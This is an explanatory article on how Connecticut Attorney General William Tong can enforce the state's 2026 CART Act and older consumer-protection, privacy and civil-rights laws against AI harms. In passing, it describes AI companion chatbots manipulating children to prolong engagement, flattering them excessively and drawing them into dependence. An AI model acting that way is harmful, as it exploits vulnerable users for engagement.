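# How Connecticut Attorney General William Tong Plans to Enforce the State's 2026 AI Law

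## The attorney general, the CART Act and Connecticut's consumer protection law

The Connecticut Artificial Intelligence Responsibility and Transparency Act, or CART Act, is a 2026 state law that regulates companion chatbots, hiring software, paid AI services and several other uses of artificial intelligence. The legislature did not create a new regulator to enforce it. For most of its rules, only the state's elected attorney general can take a company to court, so much of the law's enforcement depends on the decisions of William Tong, a Democrat who has held the office since 2019.

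A state attorney general is roughly the government's lawyer. In some states the job includes prosecuting crimes, but in Connecticut separate officials called state's attorneys do nearly all of that. Connecticut's attorney general works in civil law, defending state agencies against lawsuits, advising them, and suing companies in the state's name over matters such as deceptive selling or misuse of personal data. The judge in a case against a company can order it to change its practices, repay customers and pay the state a penalty, but can't send anyone to prison.

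Tong spent 12 years in the state House of Representatives before he became attorney general, and voters gave him a third term on 3 November 2026. *Tong wins third term as Connecticut attorney general* (Connecticut Daily Intel, 2026) reported that he led the Republican John Bolton by 62.7% to 37.3% with about 92.5% of the expected vote counted, and that the Associated Press later called the race. The new term runs for four years from January 2027, so Tong should still be in office when the act's last duties take effect.

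### How Senate Bill 5 became law

Connecticut legislators tried to regulate AI in 2025 with Senate Bill 2, which failed after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. Its successor, Senate Bill 5, started in the legislature's General Law Committee in February 2026 and went through two more committees before it reached the floor. The Senate passed it on 21 April by 32 votes to 4 and the House on 1 May by 131 to 17, according to the roll calls in LegiScan's *CT SB00005* (2026).

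Published accounts disagree about whether Lamont signed the bill on 27 May or 2 June. The last entry in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Bill History* (2026) is the governor's signature on 27 May, and the official text of the act carries the same date. Nothing in the record indicates a signing ceremony on 2 June.

The Senate rewrote much of the bill on the day it voted. The committee's version would have had the attorney general and two other officials accept applications for "safe harbor" programs, which usually give companies some protection from liability if they follow an approved scheme. Senators dropped that idea, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis* (2026). They added the rules on social media and a pilot program in which outside bodies will check whether AI models meet good standards for preventing harm. A company can use a good result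 from that program as evidence in some private injury suits, but not in a case that the attorney general or a state agency brings. On this point at least, the final text probably leaves the attorney general in a stronger position than the committee's version would have.

The official title of the law is the one on the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), and the words "CART Act" appear nowhere in its 74 pages. Lawyers use the shorter name, as in Davis Polk's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI legislation addressing multiple AI applications and use cases* (2026), a law firm's note to clients. Its authors remark that the legislature stitched together what would have been six separate bills in most states. The main parts are these:

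- Sellers of AI subscriptions must describe the limits of the service in writing, and obtain the customer's written acceptance, before they take any money.
- Frontier developers, meaning companies that train or set out to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, may not punish employees for reporting certain catastrophic risks.
- Operators of AI companions, which are chatbots that give human-like replies and can sustain a relationship across many conversations, must watch for signs of suicide risk, refer users to help and keep the chatbot from claiming to be human. Stricter rules protect users under 18.
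- Deployers of employment decision technology, meaning businesses that use software as a substantial factor in hiring, promotion, discipline or dismissal, must tell the people concerned.
- Companies whose image, audio or video generators have more than a million users a month must mark the output with data about its origin.
- Employers that file the notice federal law requires before a mass layoff must tell the state whether the layoffs are related to AI or other technological change.
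- Social media platforms must limit personalized feeds for minors and show users a health warning.

Much of the rest of the law deals with state government, with provisions for an online AI academy, limits on how agencies may use AI, and a working group on which the attorney general has a nonvoting seat. The duties on businesses take effect in stages from 1 October 2026 to 1 January 2028.

### What counts as an unfair or deceptive practice

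Legislators chose to enforce most of these duties through the Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA), the state's general law against unfair or deceptive business conduct, which dates from 1973. Its core provision, section 42-110b, forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade or commerce. The Connecticut Department of Consumer Protection's *The Connecticut Unfair Trade Practices Act (CUTPA)* explains that a business can break the law by doing something that no statute mentions.

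Connecticut judges decide whether a practice is unfair using the cigarette rule, named after a federal rule on cigarette advertising. The case notes in the Connecticut General Assembly's *Chapter 735a*, the codified text of CUTPA, list its three criteria: whether the practice offends public policy as statutes, court decisions or other sources have established it; whether it is immoral, unethical, oppressive or unscrupulous; and whether it causes substantial injury to consumers, competitors or other businesses. A practice can be unfair because it strongly meets one criterion or because it meets all three to a lesser degree. The state's Supreme Court has declined to replace this test with a narrower one based on unjustified injury, and has left any change to the legislature.

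To prove deception, a plaintiff does not have to show that the company knew its statement was false. But silence is harder to challenge than a false statement, because Connecticut courts treat a failure to disclose as deceptive only if, in light of all the circumstances, the business had a duty to disclose.

That rule matters for AI because, without a specific law, an employer that used software to rank job applications and told nobody could argue that it had no duty to disclose this. Much of the CART Act consists of duties to disclose. Legislators also declared a breach to be an unfair or deceptive practice in itself, so the attorney general does not have to show that it meets the cigarette rule. He has to prove that the company had the duty and did not carry it out, under the ordinary civil standard of more likely true than not.

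### From investigation to penalty

CUTPA allows the state to demand written answers and documents before any lawsuit exists, through what lawyers often call a civil investigative demand. On the face of the statute, this power belongs to the commissioner of consumer protection, who heads a separate department, and not to the attorney general. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Unfair Trade Practices* (2026), the current supplement to the code, the commissioner can serve a demand on anyone suspected of an unfair practice. The demand must describe the practice and allow a reasonable time for the answer, and it can require a sworn report with supporting documents. The commissioner can also subpoena witnesses and enter business premises at reasonable times. If a company refuses to cooperate, a judge in Hartford can halt the trade or suspend the company's right to do business in the state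 until it complies.

The attorney general becomes involved later, under Section 42-110m. A commissioner who has reason to believe a business has broken the law may ask the attorney general to apply to the Superior Court in the name of the state. The commissioner remains responsible for "all necessary investigative support", so an ordinary CUTPA case brought by the state involves both offices.

It is not entirely clear how that arrangement fits the CART Act, which the attorney general alone enforces. "Solely" most naturally means that Tong can sue over a breach of the act without a request from anybody. It is less clear whether the commissioner may still serve demands to help build his case, and a company that wanted to resist one would have an argument. CUTPA does preserve whatever powers the attorney general has under other statutes and the common law. Cooperation between the two offices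 may keep the question from arising in practice, but it is an odd one to leave open in a law that relies so much on investigation.

The commissioner can normally hold a hearing within the department instead of going to court. The hearing can lead to an order to stop, a civil penalty and, in smaller cases, repayment to customers. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Recommendations from the Department of Consumer Protection* (2026) raised the limit on these repayment orders from $10,000 in total to $25,000 per consumer, starting in October 2026. Hearings are presumably unavailable for the parts of the CART Act that only the attorney general enforces.

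In court, the state does not have to prove that the public suffered an injury. A judge can issue a temporary or permanent injunction to stop the practice. The judge can also order restitution to people who lost money, appoint a receiver to take control of assets, and make the company pay the state's reasonable legal fees.

The attorney general can also recover penalties of up to $5,000 for each wilful violation under section 42-110o, but these need a separate finding. Davis Polk gives the same figure but leaves out the word "wilful". That condition matters, though it is not demanding, because the company need only have been in a position where it knew or should have known that it was breaking section 42-110b. A business with legal advice will have trouble pleading ignorance of a duty that is already in force. The penalty for breaching an injunction is higher, at up to $25,000 per violation.

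Those sums are small beside the revenue of a large AI company, but the total depends on how a court counts violations, and section 42-110o does not define a single violation. Suppose an AI service with 10,000 subscribers in Connecticut wilfully failed to send any of them the required notice. The maximum penalty would be $50 million if each subscriber counted as one violation, or $5,000 if the whole failure counted as one. A judge would probably set the maximum closer to $50 million, since the service owes the notice to each consumer separately, but would still have discretion to impose less.

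Many cases never get that far. The commissioner can accept an assurance of voluntary compliance, which is a written promise to stop the conduct. It can include a payment but is not an admission of guilt. Breaking the promise counts as a wilful violation, which can carry the $5,000 penalty.

### Enforcement by the attorney general alone

Private plaintiffs can normally enforce CUTPA too, and many businesses worry about them most. Section 42-110g creates a private right of action, which lets any person who loses money or property through an unfair practice sue for damages. The court can add punitive damages and legal fees, and one plaintiff can sue on behalf of a class of customers. Plaintiffs have three years to file.

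For the CART Act, legislators kept the rest of CUTPA but removed private suits. Five sets of rules use nearly the same formula: those on AI subscriptions, AI companions in general, AI companions for minors, employment decision technology and marked media. A breach is an unfair or deceptive trade practice under section 42-110b, which allows the court orders and penalties described above, and enforcement belongs "solely" to the attorney general. To remove doubt, the formula adds that section 42-110g does not apply and that no one may read the section as a basis for a private suit. The rules for minors who use AI companions omit that addition. Two parts of the act do not follow the formula. Breaches of the social media rules are ordinary CUTPA violations, with no statement that only the attorney general can enforce them, and the whistleblower rules have their own penalty.

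Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026), a law firm's review of the year's changes to CUTPA, traces the formula to 2022, when legislators used it for the Connecticut Data Privacy Act, which gives residents rights over their personal data. The number of such provisions rose from four to twelve in the 2026 session, and nearly all of them concern technology. In older areas, the legislature had mostly expanded the rights of people who sue. A 1979 amendment let people sue businesses they had not dealt with directly, and a 1995 amendment gave them a right to a jury.

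The case for barring private suits rests on how new and loosely worded these duties are. An operator of an AI companion must use "evidence-based methods" to detect suicide risk, and must have measures that meet "industry standards" to stop the chatbot from, among other things, "excessively praising" a child to prolong a conversation. Reasonable people will disagree about what those phrases require. If private suits were allowed, many plaintiffs' lawyers would test the wording at once before different judges, and each lawyer would have a financial interest in the broadest reading. A small software company could face a class action over a clumsy subscription notice that did little harm. The attorney general's office can choose one reading, publish it, apply it to everyone and ask for corrections before seeking money. Wiggin and Dana see a hint of that approach in the hiring provisions, which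 let the attorney general give a business time to fix a breach before he sues. They advise technology companies to think more about their relations with his office than about reserves for private litigation.

The objection is that if the attorney general does not sue, nobody will. He may lack the staff, evidence or interest to bring a case, and a resident who thinks a company has broken the act cannot make him sue. The attorney general is also elected, so a successor with other priorities could leave the law unenforced. In California, by contrast, anyone harmed by a violation of the companion chatbot law can sue for an injunction, legal fees, and either actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to Davis Polk.

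How much residents gave up depends on the kind of harm, more than either argument reflects. The loss is largest for paid subscriptions. Connecticut courts require buyers to show only that they bought something partly because of an unfair practice and that it differed from what they had bargained for. A subscriber whose AI service was cut back without notice might well have met that standard, and class actions are designed for small losses spread over many people.

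The parents of a child whom an AI companion had drawn into dependence, by contrast, would often have had to rely on another kind of claim anyway. Section 42-110g covers losses of money or property, and a Connecticut appeals court has held that emotional distress is not such a loss, though the state's Supreme Court has allowed recovery under CUTPA for physical injuries that result directly from wrongful advertising. Other claims, such as negligence, appear to survive, since the section on the verification pilot is written on the assumption that private parties will keep suing over injuries caused by AI models. A job applicant who never received a notice about hiring software would also have struggled to show a loss of money, but can still bring a discrimination complaint if the software treated people unequally.

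Section 42-110d also provides a modest check on an attorney general who does nothing. It makes the records of a CUTPA investigation public once the investigation is over, even if it ended without action. The commissioner could previously withhold them for no more than 18 months, but the Connecticut General Assembly voted in 2026 to allow withholding until the investigation closes, however long that takes. Outsiders may therefore wait some time to learn which complaints about AI companies the state investigated and then dropped. Complaints that never led to an investigation are even harder to trace.

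## What Tong said in September 2026, and what was in force

On 16 September, two weeks before the CART Act's first duties on businesses began, Tong's office published a press release about the Act for consumers and businesses. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) opens by stating that, from 1 October 2026, residents would "enjoy additional privacy rights" under new laws on artificial intelligence, facial recognition, genetic data, surveillance pricing and data brokers.

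The notice first discusses Senate Bill 4, a separate privacy law. The office then calls the CART Act "one of the most comprehensive" AI laws in the country. That is a fair description of how many subjects the act covers, but it doesn't mean the act is strict on any of them.

Seven protections follow, five of them under the heading "Chatbots and Kids". Companies that offer chatbots to children must have a protocol for chats that suggest a risk of self-harm, and must offer parental controls. Their chatbots may not send children harmful communications, or encourage violence, substance abuse or disordered eating. Romantic or sexual exchanges with children are also forbidden, as are manipulative ways of keeping them on the platform. The other two protections, under "AI and Employment", require employers to give written notice when they use AI to make a decision that affects someone's terms of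 work, and forbid them to use AI to discriminate.

Tong's own statement is much sharper than the lists. He said that Big Tech was in a "warp-speed arms race", and that the companies knew their conduct was "reckless and potentially catastrophic" but weren't stopping. He said Connecticut was doing everything it could, "through legislation and litigation", to protect privacy and safety online. He expected no help from the federal government, saying that "Trump's Washington is unable and unwilling to do this work", and that states would therefore have to keep strengthening their laws.

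Tong had used some of this language before. In a 2025 letter, a bipartisan coalition of attorneys general asked 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Character Technologies, for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings. In his office's release about the letter, Tong said that AI companies were in "an arms race", with "little regard to the consequences". By September 2026 he was making the more serious charge that they knew they were reckless, though he made it against the industry and not any particular company. Oddly, the notice omits the one part of the CART Act that deals with catastrophic risk, the protection for whistleblowers at frontier developers.

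A week later, despite his low opinion of Washington, Tong was one of 26 attorneys general who urged Congress to regulate the most advanced AI systems, as Connecticut Daily Intel reported in *Connecticut and Other States Urge Congress to Regulate AI* (2026).

### The start dates

The act's sections have different start dates, and only one of the seven announced protections began on 1 October 2026. The table compares each protection with the statute, then lists the main duties on businesses that the notice leaves out.

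| Protection as announced | Section of the act | Date the duty binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol for chats that indicate a risk of self-harm | 5 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only |
| Parental controls | 6 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only |
| No harmful communications to children | 6 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only |
| No encouragement of violence, substance abuse or disordered eating | 6 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only |
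| No romantic or sexual interactions with children, and no manipulative engagement | 6 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only |
| Written notice of AI use in employment decisions | 10 | 1 October 2027, for technology deployed from that date | Attorney general only |
| No use of AI to discriminate against employees | 13 and 14 | 1 October 2026 | Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, or a court |
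| *Not announced:* written terms for AI subscriptions, and the customer's acceptance, before payment | 1 | 1 October 2026 | Attorney general only |
| *Not announced:* no retaliation against whistleblowers at frontier developers | 2 | 1 October 2026 | Attorney general |
| *Not announced:* anonymous reporting process at large frontier developers | 2 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |
| *Not announced:* no AI companion may claim to be human, to users of any age | 5 | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general only |
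| *Not announced:* information from developers of employment decision technology, and disclosure to people who interact with it | 8 and 9 | 1 October 2027, for technology deployed from that date | Attorney general only |
| *Not announced:* data about the origin of AI-generated images, audio and video | 15 | 1 October 2026 | Attorney general only |
| *Not announced:* statement of whether mass layoffs are related to AI or other technological change | 26 | 1 October 2026 | No enforcer named; employers report to the Labor Department |
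| *Not announced:* limits on personalized social media feeds for minors | 39 | 1 January 2028 | Open to ordinary CUTPA enforcement, not reserved to the attorney general |

The one announced protection that began on time is a smaller change than it sounds, because Connecticut employers already could not legally discriminate, whatever tools they used. Sections 13 and 14 add that an employer cannot use the software as a defense. They also let a court or the Commission on Human Rights and Opportunities, the state agency that hears discrimination complaints, consider whether the employer tested the software for bias. Neither section mentions the attorney general, so any role for Tong in such a case would have to come from another law.

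On 1 October, Tong could not have used his new exclusive powers to enforce any of the seven protections his office had announced. He could have used the act against a company that sold AI subscriptions without the required notice, a frontier developer with a policy of punishing whistleblowers, or the provider of a popular image generator that left out data about the origin of its output. Those were the duties on AI companies in force at the time, and his office's notice did not mention them.

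Sections 8 to 12 are labeled "Effective October 1, 2026", but the employment disclosure duties apply only to technology deployed on or after October 1, 2027. Under the act, deploying a technology means putting it into use. A company that has screened job applications with the same software since 2025 could therefore argue that it deployed the software before the cutoff and never has to give the notice. The attorney general could reply that section 10 covers deploying software to produce output for a decision about a particular person, so each new use counts as a deployment. His reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but the text doesn't settle the matter.

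There is no such difficulty with the chatbot rules. Sections 4, 5 and 6 each carry the label "Effective January 1, 2027".

The notice also differs from the act in substance. The act's self-harm protocol covers users of every age, but the notice mentions it only in connection with children. Other items in the notice make the law sound stricter than it is. Section 6 requires operators to have measures, at least as good as industry standards, to prevent certain kinds of output. No section prohibits a chatbot outright from sending a child a harmful message, so an operator whose chatbot sent one despite good measures might not have broken the law.

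### A consumer notice or an enforcement plan

Most of this can be explained innocently. Tong's office was describing several laws at once in a short document about privacy, which refers readers to a page on the Connecticut Data Privacy Act for more information, and offices usually simplify when they write for the general public. The opening sentence isn't strictly false, because some rights related to AI did begin on 1 October. It is misleading because the CART Act lists, which have no dates, appear under it.

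That explanation is probably right, but two details don't fit it well. The office did give a later date for one item under Senate Bill 4, a registry that data brokers must join by 1 January 2027. It could easily have added that the chatbot rules begin on the same day. The omission of the subscription rule is harder to explain, since a notice about consumer rights that begin on 1 October would be expected to include the right to know an AI service's limits before paying for it. Most likely, the office picked the protections it thought people cared about most without much attention to when each one started.

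The consequences are modest but not trivial. A parent who complained about a chatbot in October would have been relying on rules that were not yet in force, and the office would have needed an older law to act. A chatbot company that believed the notice would have prepared three months early, which does no harm. A small seller of AI subscriptions was worse off, because its new duty was two weeks away and the notice did not mention it.

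Small businesses could also misread the office's remark that not every company is covered. The revenue thresholds the office mentions belong to the Connecticut Data Privacy Act. The CART Act's definition of an operator has no revenue threshold, so a two-person company that runs an AI companion has the same duties as a large one.

Local headlines gave the October date. The public radio station WSHU published *New CT laws on data privacy and AI take effect next month* (Roman, 2026) the day after the notice, and the news site CT Mirror ran an explainer, *New CT AI, data privacy laws go into effect Oct. 1* (Lockhart, 2026). CT Mirror's summary of an earlier article, *CT laws effective Oct. 1* (Sharp, 2026), was more precise. It described nearly 100 state laws that would "fully or partially" take effect that day, and the CART Act is one that takes effect only partially.

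The clearest account of the dates came from the University of Connecticut's student newspaper. In *New AI regulation law goes into effect Oct. 1*, Bunnell (2026) began with the subscription and whistleblower rules, then explained that the protocol for AI companions would not start until January. Her article may also explain the conflicting dates for Governor Lamont's signature. A photo caption dates Lamont's speech at a signing event to 2 June, so he may well have signed the bill on 27 May and held a public event the following week.

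### What the notice commits the office to

The notice does not legally bind the office. Tong cannot change a statutory start date with a press release, and nobody could use this one to make him sue. It may still indicate what he intends to do, but how much is an open question.

Tong's phrase about "legislation and litigation" described what Connecticut was already doing. He did not say that he would bring cases under the CART Act. When he discussed the future, he talked about states updating their laws as the technology changes. The act provides one way to do that, since its working group must propose further AI legislation by 1 February 2027.

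Tong did state some priorities, but he presented them as benefits of the new laws, not as a plan for cases. He called the laws significant steps to "protect our kids from dangerous chatbots", safeguard privacy and prevent unfair pricing. His statement puts children first and does not mention employment. He was more direct in his office's release *Attorney General Tong Announces Investigation into Kik Messenger App*, about a messaging service popular with minors, where he promised to bring "the full weight of our law enforcement authority" to bear on large technology companies to keep children safe. The release names Meta, TikTok, YouTube, Snap and Roblox as companies or services that he had acted against or warned, or was investigating. Those are mostly social media and gaming businesses, so his promise is better evidence of whom he wants to protect than of how he would use an AI law.

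The emphasis of the September notice suggests the same conclusion, since five of the seven protections concern children and chatbots. Of the inferences drawn from the notice, I would be most cautious about this one.

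## AI harms under laws older than the CART Act

Until January 2027, a Connecticut parent with a complaint about a chatbot has to rely on laws written for other purposes. So does a tenant whose application was rejected by a landlord's software, or a shopper who trusted a fake review written by AI. Little will change for the tenant and the shopper in January, because the CART Act doesn't cover rental screening or fake reviews.

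On 25 February 2026, when Connecticut had no general AI law, Tong released a memorandum explaining what he could do about AI harms under existing laws. It is addressed to state officials, agencies and "concerned parties" and covers civil rights, privacy and data security, unfair trade practices, and antitrust. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Releases Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the opening, where Tong lists tenant screening, hiring, loans, insurance claims and targeted advertising among the ways businesses use AI. His example of obvious harm was the spread of nonconsensual sexual images on Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

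The memorandum creates no new duties, and a judge could reject Tong's reading of any of these laws. It is mainly useful to businesses as a preview of the arguments his office would make. Businesses got further guidance that year when Senate Bills 4 and 5 passed. Privacy World's *Old Laws, New Tricks* (2026), by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, had said that several pending bills, including those two, seemed unlikely to pass before the session ended on 6 May.

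### What Tong thinks existing law covers

Federal and state civil rights laws forbid discrimination based on traits such as race, sex, age and disability in hiring, housing, lending, insurance and health care. According to Sheppard's *Connecticut AG Issues Memorandum on Application of Existing Laws to AI*, Tong believes these laws apply to automated decisions just as they do to any others. A landlord whose screening program rejected Black applicants more often than others, without a lawful reason, could not defend the result by saying that the program made the decision.

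Tong doesn't need the CART Act to bring such a case. Privacy World cites section 3-129g of the general statutes, which lets his office enforce federal antidiscrimination laws, and he can also enforce Connecticut's own. According to *Algorithmic Accountability* (2026), an account of the memorandum by the software vendor Captain Compliance, Tong also stressed that federal statutes such as the Fair Housing Act still apply after Washington withdrew its guidance on AI. Getting evidence is harder, because a rejected tenant may never learn that a program scored her application and so has little reason to complain.

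The CTDPA gives the office more specific rules to enforce. A company may collect only the personal data it reasonably needs for purposes it has disclosed. It must get consent before processing sensitive data, which includes health information, biometric identifiers and precise location. A fitness app that fed its users' health data into an AI coach without asking them would probably break that rule. Companies must also assess the risks in writing before profiling people in ways that could cause financial injury or unlawful unequal treatment.

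Since 1 July 2026, privacy notices have had to state whether a company collects, uses or sells personal data to train large language models, the kind of AI behind most chatbots. According to Privacy World, Tong holds that a developer that buys a dataset containing Connecticut residents' data must ensure that the sellers gave those residents proper notice. A company that decides to train a model on data it already holds must notify people of the change and let them withdraw their earlier consent.

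The CTDPA lets residents ask a company to delete their data. *Old Dog, New Tricks* (Charfoos and Reed, 2026) reports that Tong expects companies to honor these requests even after the data has gone into an AI system, which is probably his most ambitious claim about the law. Removing data from a trained model is harder than deleting a row from a database, because training on one person's data slightly changes a very large number of the model's internal values, and everyone else's data changes the same values. The surest way to remove one person's influence is to retrain the model without their data, which would be far too expensive for a single request. A company might instead offer to stop the model from repeating the data, but it isn't clear whether Tong would accept that as deletion.

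Two other laws deal with data security. The Safeguards Law requires businesses to protect the personal information they hold, and the breach notification law requires them to tell residents and the attorney general when somebody gains unauthorized access to it. A business could violate both laws if its customer service chatbot revealed one customer's Social Security number to another.

CUTPA covers most of the remaining harms. The memorandum's examples include false claims about a product's price or quality, invented reviews, fake celebrity endorsements, and AI tools that sellers market as a guaranteed source of income. A seller would be liable even if they sincerely believed the income was guaranteed.

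Antitrust law forbids competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or rig bids, including through shared software. In 2024, two years before the CART Act, Tong joined the US Justice Department and seven other states in suing RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Lawsuit Against RealPage Inc. for Alleged Antitrust Violations* (2024). The states say that landlords used the software to exchange confidential pricing information and align their rents. One of the landlords, LivCor, agreed in June 2026 to pay $7 million to settle with Tong and eight other attorneys general, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $7 Million Settlement with Property Management Company, LivCor* (2026). On 6 October the Connecticut Attorney General (2026) announced that a court had refused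 to dismiss the case against RealPage.

EPIC's *Connecticut AG Issues Report on How Existing State Law Applies to AI* (2026) notes that Tong did not go through the criminal statutes, although he acknowledged that they could also apply to AI. The omission is unsurprising, since he brings civil cases.

### How the office enforces privacy law

The Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026) gives figures on how the office uses its privacy powers. It came out on 5 February, almost three weeks before the memorandum. Since its previous report, the office had received almost 70 new complaints under the CTDPA and more than 60 about data breaches. Companies sent it over 1,830 breach notices in 2025, slightly fewer than the year before, and it sent 63 warning letters about late notices.

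About 70 complaints is a small number for a state of some 3.6 million people. Twenty-two of them involved organizations or data that may have been exempt from the CTDPA. Many of those 22 concerned people-search websites, which compile profiles of individuals from records they describe as public.

The report describes six settlements from 2025 in which companies paid Connecticut. CUTPA also allows a company to settle by promising in writing to stop a practice, which is called an assurance of voluntary compliance. All six settlements took this form, so none of the cases went to trial.

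| Company | What went wrong | Connecticut residents affected | Payment to Connecticut | Payment per resident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omni Healthcare | Reported a ransomware attack more than 14 months after it happened | 330 | $105,000 | about $318 |
| Fresenius | Data breach at a dialysis provider | 9,483 | $116,085 | about $12 |
| Illuminate Education | Lacked basic security for student data | 26,680 | $150,000 | about $6 |
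| WebTPA | Data breach at a benefits administrator | 49,855 | $200,000 | about $4 |
| PharMerica | Weak security and late, incomplete notice | 105,057 | $200,000 | about $2 |
| TicketNetwork | Left its privacy notice defective after a warning | Not applicable | $85,000 | Not applicable |

The payments total about $856,000 and aren't proportional to the number of people affected. Omni paid more than half as much as PharMerica over a breach that affected a tiny fraction as many residents, and the office attributed Omni's payment to its delay in giving notice. The office starts the 60-day limit for notice when a company becomes aware of suspicious activity, not when it has worked out the damage. An AI company whose chatbot began to leak personal data would therefore be unwise to delay notice until its engineers understood the cause.

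The office's first settlement under the CTDPA, which took effect in July 2023, was with TicketNetwork. In November 2023, the office sent the company a cure notice, which identified violations and gave it 60 days to fix them. TicketNetwork's privacy notice was close to unreadable and left out some of residents' rights, and the tools it offered for using those rights didn't work. The company took more than a year to fix these problems. The office seems to have required a payment mainly because TicketNetwork ignored a fairly generous chance to avoid one.

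Apart from chatbots, the office's priorities in the report mostly concern people's control over their data. The office has run five rounds of checks on privacy notices, and several more on cookie banners that make refusing cookies harder than accepting them. In August 2025 it joined California and Colorado in writing to businesses that appeared to ignore a browser signal users send to opt out of targeted advertising. It was also investigating a fertility-tracking app and had questioned a large data broker about health data. It intervened in the bankruptcy of the genetic testing company 23andMe to protect customers' data.

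The attorney general's office calls protecting children online a "topmost priority" and has written to social media companies, a messaging service and game makers about children's data. In the first year of the CTDPA's rules for minors, it issued only two notices of violation under them and relied more on requests for information, because many of the problems were too complex to fix quickly. It also asks for companies' risk assessments, which they must hand over. This could be the most useful part of the CTDPA for AI, because a company that has honestly listed the ways its product might harm children has given the state evidence for its case.

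None of the six settlements concerned an AI system. They show that the attorney general's office can get companies to correct notices and improve security, but they are weak evidence that the office could prove what happened inside a model.

### The powers legislators added in 2026

Two sets of changes to the CTDPA took effect in 2026. The first, which legislators passed in 2025 partly at the office's request, took effect on 1 July. The CTDPA now covers businesses that handle the data of more than 35,000 residents, down from 100,000, and any business that processes sensitive data or sells personal data at all. This brings in many smaller AI companies. Companies also may no longer use minors' data for targeted advertising, or use design features that significantly extend minors' time online, even with consent.

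The important change for automated decisions removed the word "solely". Residents could previously opt out of profiling only when a decision with legal or similarly significant effects was solely automated. A large landlord could have argued that the right didn't apply because an employee clicked "approve" on each recommendation from its software. The right now covers any automated processing that produces a decision with those effects, and residents can also contest the result.

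The second set came from Senate Bill 4, which the governor signed on 27 May 2026, and two companion bills. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm*, the three bills ban the sale of precise location data and narrow the exception for publicly available information, which had frustrated the office when it dealt with people-search sites. From 1 October, a store that uses facial recognition for security without customers' consent must put up signs at its entrances and may match faces only against its own database. Genetic testing companies need express consent to use a customer's data. The narrower exception and the genetic privacy rules match requests in the office's enforcement report.

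Some of the new authority went to the Department of Consumer Protection, which will run the registry of data brokers and a system through which residents can ask all of them at once to delete their data. Tong alone will enforce the rules on surveillance pricing, which means using someone's personal data to set their price. The rules will generally bar retailers and food delivery services from doing this, and will require most other businesses that raise a price this way online to disclose it. Future of Privacy Forum says these rules take effect on 1 February 2027, so Tong's September notice gave too early a date for this right as well.

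Legislators were quicker to act on AI-generated sexual images. CT Mirror (2026) reported that Tong appeared with members of the legislature's Judiciary Committee on 23 April to argue for House Bill 5312, which addresses such images. He had written the 2015 law that made it a crime to share intimate images without consent in order to harm someone. In the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Statement Praising Passage of Legislation Strengthening Enforcement* (2026), he called deepfakes "digital sexual assault" and promised to use his full authority against abusers and those who help them.

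The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Establishing a Civil Action* (2026), which the governor approved the day before he signed the CART Act, took effect on 1 October. A victim, or Tong's office, can ask a platform to remove a synthetic intimate image. The platform then has 48 hours to take it down and make reasonable efforts to find copies. If it fails, Tong can ask the Superior Court for a penalty of up to $25,000 a day for an individual harmed and add a CUTPA claim to the same case. One victim's image left up for 30 days past the deadline could cost a platform $750,000. CUTPA allows at most $5,000 for a wilful violation, while the new penalty doesn't require proof of wilfulness.

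Victims can also sue the person who shared the image, if that person did it knowingly and meant to harm them. They can recover damages for emotional distress, which a plaintiff generally can't get under CUTPA. A victim's claim under the act is against that person, and only the attorney general can seek the penalty from a platform. This is narrower than the right to take action against "abusers and platforms" that Tong's office described in its statement.

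According to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *An Act Establishing a Civil Action* (2026), the image must also be virtually indistinguishable from a real depiction of an identifiable person, so an obvious cartoon would not count. The act generally defines a platform as a service that hosts users' material or regularly publishes nonconsensual images, so an app that creates a sexual image and gives it only to the customer who asked for it probably falls outside the act. Tong would need CUTPA or some other law to take action against the app itself.

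### The case against Meta

In the memorandum, Tong cites his litigation against Meta over addictive design as an example of holding a company to account for misusing algorithms, though it concerns social media platforms rather than chatbots. The case also best illustrates how his office handles a technology case that it can't resolve by sending a letter.

Nearly every state attorney general began working together in 2021 to investigate how social media companies attract young users. On 24 October 2023, more than 40 states sued Meta, as Connecticut Public's *States sue Meta, claiming Instagram, Facebook fueled youth mental health crisis* (2023) reported. The states argued that the company designed Instagram to be addictive, knew from its own documents that this harmed children's mental health, and misled the public about safety. States can sue over deception and knowingly harmful design without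 a special law on social media, and Connecticut had none in force.

A child safety trial between Meta and a group of states began in federal court in Oakland, California, in August 2026. California's attorney general spoke to reporters after opening statements on 18 August, and the two sides announced a $17 billion settlement on 26 August (Connecticut Public, *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial*, 2026). The Associated Press mentioned the settlement again in October, in coverage of new lawsuits against OpenAI.

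Connecticut will get up to $265.4 million from the settlement, at least half of it for repairing harm to young people through programs such as crisis support and summer schools, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $17.1 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must pay the states a combined $12.19 billion over ten years, and the total rises to $17.1 billion only if TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat accept comparable terms. If they don't, and Connecticut's share shrinks in proportion, the state could receive closer to $190 million. The Office of Governor Lamont's *Governor Lamont Statement on Multistate Settlement with Meta Regarding Child Safety* (2026) gives the higher figure without that condition. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers also had to approve the agreement.

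The product changes probably matter more than the money. Children will have a combined limit of two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook, with a forced pause after 15 minutes of continuous use and again at 60 and 90 minutes. Meta must block their access between midnight and 6 a.m., verify ages more reliably, and let parents turn off algorithmic feeds. An independent auditor and the states will check whether the measures work. Tong told TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat that they are next.

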